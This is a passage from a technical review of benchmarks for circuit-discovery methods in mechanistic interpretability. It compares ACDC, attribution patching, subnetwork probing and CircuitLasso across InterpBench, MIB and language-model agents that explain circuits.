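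Integrated gradients largely avoids this problem because it averages the slope over several points. At a = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the slope's magnitude is about 20.0, 19.9, 10.0, 0.13 and 0.0009. Their average, 10.0, matches the true effect. This fits the method's good results on InterpBench.

Small gradients are not a complete explanation, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Making every score 10,000 times smaller would leave it unchanged, so the gradients have to shrink unevenly to do any harm. This could happen when a method averages over inputs. In the example, the slope is almost 150 times as large on an input with z = 5 as on one with z = 10, so a few inputs on which the network is less confident could determine most of the ranking. Subnetwork probing is an exception because it weighs the loss against a fixed penalty, so shrinking all its gradients equally would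 make the penalty relatively stronger.

The choice of loss also matters. If a researcher measures the effect on z itself, the slope in the example is 20 everywhere, so edge attribution patching gives the exact effect. *MIB* uses a score difference of this kind. On its semi-synthetic network for indirect object identification, plain edge attribution patching had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.71 and 0.81 for two integrated-gradients versions. This is only one network, but it suggests that SIIT training does not always put the plain method at a disadvantage.

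### The 2026 rerun

Tan and colleagues reran the same methods in 2026 on the 16 networks they had kept for testing, 15 of them from InterpBench. The table gives AUROC for finding the right connections, using every threshold available for each method:

| Method | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.956 |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.975 | 0.949 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.960 | 0.896 |
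| Edgewise subnetwork probing | 0.855 | 0.847 |
| Node-level subnetwork probing | 0.848 | 0.819 |

ACDC and integrated gradients are again close together at the top. Plain edge attribution patching has moved from last place to third, although it still does badly on some networks, which lowers its mean. Edgewise subnetwork probing, which was close to the leaders in 2024, is now well behind them.

Several things differed between the two studies, so it is hard to say why the results for these two methods changed. The tasks were different, and many of the newer networks came from the revised version of SIIT. Tan and colleagues also used validation data to decide whether to rank connections by their raw scores or by the size of the scores. This choice can matter a lot because a connection that pushes strongly against the right answer has a large negative score, which puts it near the bottom of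 a raw ranking but near the top of a ranking by size.

The ranking also depends on how researchers compute AUROC. In their main evaluation, Tan and colleagues kept a fixed share of the connections at each of ten levels, from 0.1% to 100%, and joined the points with straight lines, rather than using every threshold. Integrated gradients then had the highest median. ACDC dropped from first place, and its median was slightly below the 0.946 of Tan and colleagues' new method, which learns from other networks with known circuits.

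With only ten levels, a tiny change in the ranking can have a large effect. Suppose a network has 100 connections, four of them in the circuit, and a method ranks three of the four at the top. The table shows what happens if the fourth comes in 20th or 21st place:

| Place of the fourth connection | AUROC with every threshold | AUROC with ten levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20th | 0.958 | 0.967 |
| 21st | 0.956 | 0.915 |

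The ten levels include 20% and 50% but none in between. A connection in 21st place just misses the 20% level, so the calculation treats it almost as if it were much further down. The gap of 0.004 between the top two medians is far smaller than this effect, so it would be unwise to conclude that either method is better.

Using every threshold has a drawback too, because ACDC and subnetwork probing give at most 16 points for the curve, while the attribution methods give one for every distinct score. Tan and colleagues prefer the ten levels because every method then has to produce circuits of the same sizes.

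A method can also have a high AUROC and still select a poor circuit. The median true circuit in these networks has 5.7% of the connections, so a method can rank nearly all the wrong connections in the bottom half and still make many mistakes near the top of its ranking. When Tan and colleagues limited each method to circuits no larger than the true one, a median of 71% of the connections ACDC selected were correct, and it found 56% of the true ones. Plain edge attribution patching did about as well, with 60% of its selected connections correct and 59% of the true ones found.

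### A method without interventions

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, tested a very different method on InterpBench. CircuitLasso does not intervene on the network or use its gradients. It records the activations on many inputs and uses linear regression to predict each component's activations from those of earlier components. If H holds all the activations, it looks for the matrix A that minimises

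‖H − AᵀH‖² + λ‖A‖₁,

where A can only link earlier components to later ones. The second term pushes most entries of A to zero, and the remaining entries give the circuit.

Yin and colleagues counted how many connections they would have to add or remove to turn each method's circuit into the true one. On the 16 main tasks and indirect object identification, CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 errors, compared with 2.98 for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients and 3.61 for edge attribution patching without them. CircuitLasso took about 16 seconds per task, a third as long as the version with integrated gradients. Yin and colleagues did not test ACDC.

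These error counts are less impressive than they look, because the circuits are so small. Yin and colleagues count 53 connections across the 16 main circuits, so a method that returned no connections would average 3.3 errors. On the same 16 tasks, CircuitLasso averaged about 2.4, integrated gradients 2.2 and plain edge attribution patching 3.1. Most of the errors were missed connections.

A method based on correlations may also do less well on a language model. The model runs many computations at once, and their activations can be correlated without one causing the other. Yin and colleagues found this kind of problem in GPT-2 small, where their circuits linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to one for hunger and thirst. They think this happened because the two ideas often occur together in the training sentences.

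### Rankings on language models

On language models, *MIB* scores methods by faithfulness, which measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when activations from an altered input replace everything else. Let m be the score of the right answer minus the score of the answer to the altered input. The faithfulness of a circuit C in a model N is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where ∅ is the model with everything replaced. If m is 4 for the full model, −2 with everything replaced and 2.5 for the circuit, then f = 4.5/6 = 0.75.

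The benchmark computes f for circuits of ten sizes. Its circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the resulting curve and the line f = 1, so lower is better and 0 is perfect.

Switching from AUROC to CMD can change the ranking of methods even on the same networks. Tan and colleagues calculated both for their 16 networks. By average CMD, ACDC came first with 0.043, followed by edgewise subnetwork probing (0.047), integrated gradients (0.054), node-level subnetwork probing (0.138) and plain edge attribution patching (0.168). Plain edge attribution patching fell from third to last, and edgewise subnetwork probing rose from fourth to second. The rise makes sense because subnetwork probing searches directly for a small circuit that preserves the network's behaviour, and such a circuit can differ from the true one.

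Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n methods without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a method's two ranks. For the five methods here, Σd² is 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. Two random orderings of five methods would agree at least this well more than a fifth of the time.

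The next table gives *MIB*'s results for indirect object identification. The first numeric column shows AUROC on the semi-synthetic network (higher is better), and the others show CMD on language models (lower is better). Unless otherwise noted, the methods use replacement values from an altered input.

| Method | Semi-synthetic | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
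| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Same, with average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Same, with learned values | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | not run | not run |
| Integrated gradients along the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients along the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
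| Node attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Same, with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | not run | not run |

Exact edge patching replaces the value passed along each connection in turn and measures the effect. The information flow routes method identifies components whose output resembles a later component's input, without intervening on the model. Uniform gradient sampling learns which connections to keep, much as edgewise subnetwork probing does.

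Some of *MIB*'s results agree with InterpBench's. Integrated gradients ranks at or near the top on the language models, and methods that score connections mostly beat methods that score components. The second result may partly reflect the scoring, because *MIB* treats each selected component as if the method had selected all its outgoing connections, which makes it hard for component-scoring methods to build small circuits.

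Other methods performed differently on the semi-synthetic network than on ordinary language models. Exact edge patching was the best method on GPT-2 small but did worse than random scores on the semi-synthetic network. It is very slow, so the researchers ran it on fewer examples, which may have hurt its score. Information flow routes did as well as one version of integrated gradients on the semi-synthetic network but worse than random on Gemma and Llama. This mismatch is a reason to be cautious about CircuitLasso's results on InterpBench, since CircuitLasso, like information flow routes, doesn't intervene on the network.

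*MIB* does not report rank correlations, but its scores for the ten methods (leaving out random scores) give the following values:

| Networks compared | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Semi-synthetic and GPT-2 small | −0.03 |
| Semi-synthetic and Qwen | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 small and Qwen | 0.47 |

The semi-synthetic network predicted the ranking on Qwen slightly better than GPT-2 small did, even though the rankings on both language models used the same measure. The correlation with GPT-2 small depends heavily on exact edge patching and rises to about 0.35 without it. With only ten methods, several of them closely related, none of these figures is precise. But they show that the ranking on one language model can poorly predict the ranking on another, so it is unreasonable to expect a test network to predict both.

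Rankings also change with the task. Integrated gradients along the activations was the best method on the semi-synthetic network, but it did worse than plain edge attribution patching on science questions in Llama. Its CMD was 0.30 against 0.11 on the easier set, and 0.37 against 0.18 on the harder one. The benchmark did not include ACDC or subnetwork probing, so it cannot test InterpBench's clearest result, that ACDC beats node-level subnetwork probing.

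*MIB* also tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable. A method that learns directions with help from a known algorithm did best overall, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. In one test, the researchers looked for where Gemma stores the position of the correct answer to easy science questions. Swapping what they found had the predicted effect 76% of the time with the learned directions, 63% with neurons and 54% with autoencoder features, averaged over layers. InterpBench has no comparable ranking.

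### Language models as circuit explainers

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* tests whether language models can explain what each component of a circuit does once the circuit has been found. An agent receives the circuit and some example inputs and outputs. For each component, it studies the activations, proposes an explanation and writes code to test the explanation by intervening. If the test fails, the agent tries again.

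The researchers compared four language models on 84 InterpBench circuits. They scored whether the agent chose the right label for each component from five options, how accurate its written explanation was, and whether it worked out what the whole circuit does:

| Language model | Right label | Quality of explanation (0 to 1) | Right task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
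| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

Always choosing the most common label would be right 44% of the time, so the labels are a fairly easy test. The stronger models usually proposed explanations that fitted their observations, and more often made mistakes later, by designing incomplete tests or writing code that failed. Much stronger models have come out since, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now.

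On the circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers, Claude explained eight of the ten components correctly, while GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. Claude also did better than GPT-5.4 on InterpBench, and both did better on this natural circuit than their InterpBench average. A single circuit isn't enough to show that natural circuits are easier to explain, and the agents may have remembered some of the answers because other researchers had already published an analysis of this one. InterpBench's circuits carry less of this risk, an advantage unrelated to how realistic their weights are.

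### A direct comparison

None of these studies ran a full set of methods on compiled, semi-synthetic and natural networks that do the same task. Gupta and colleagues came closest with the matched networks they trained to measure realism, but they ran only ACDC on all three kinds.

Running the other methods on these networks would be a good next step. Researchers could score every method by CMD on all three kinds of network, and by AUROC on the two kinds with known circuits, then report the rank correlations between the kinds of network. If the ranking on semi-synthetic networks matched the ranking on natural ones much better than the ranking on compiled networks did, the extra realism would be worth the effort. If both matched it equally well, compiled networks would be good enough for choosing between methods.

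The correlations would need a baseline, because even two natural networks with different random starting weights might not produce the same ranking. Researchers could measure this baseline by training several natural networks for each task. Sun and Toneva's sets of variants could provide a baseline for semi-synthetic networks.

These networks would all be small and each do only one task, so the comparison would test the effect of training rather than size. To learn whether InterpBench's ranking holds for language models, researchers could start by adding ACDC and both versions of subnetwork probing to *MIB*. ACDC tests connections one at a time, so it may be too slow for the largest models, but not for GPT-2 small.
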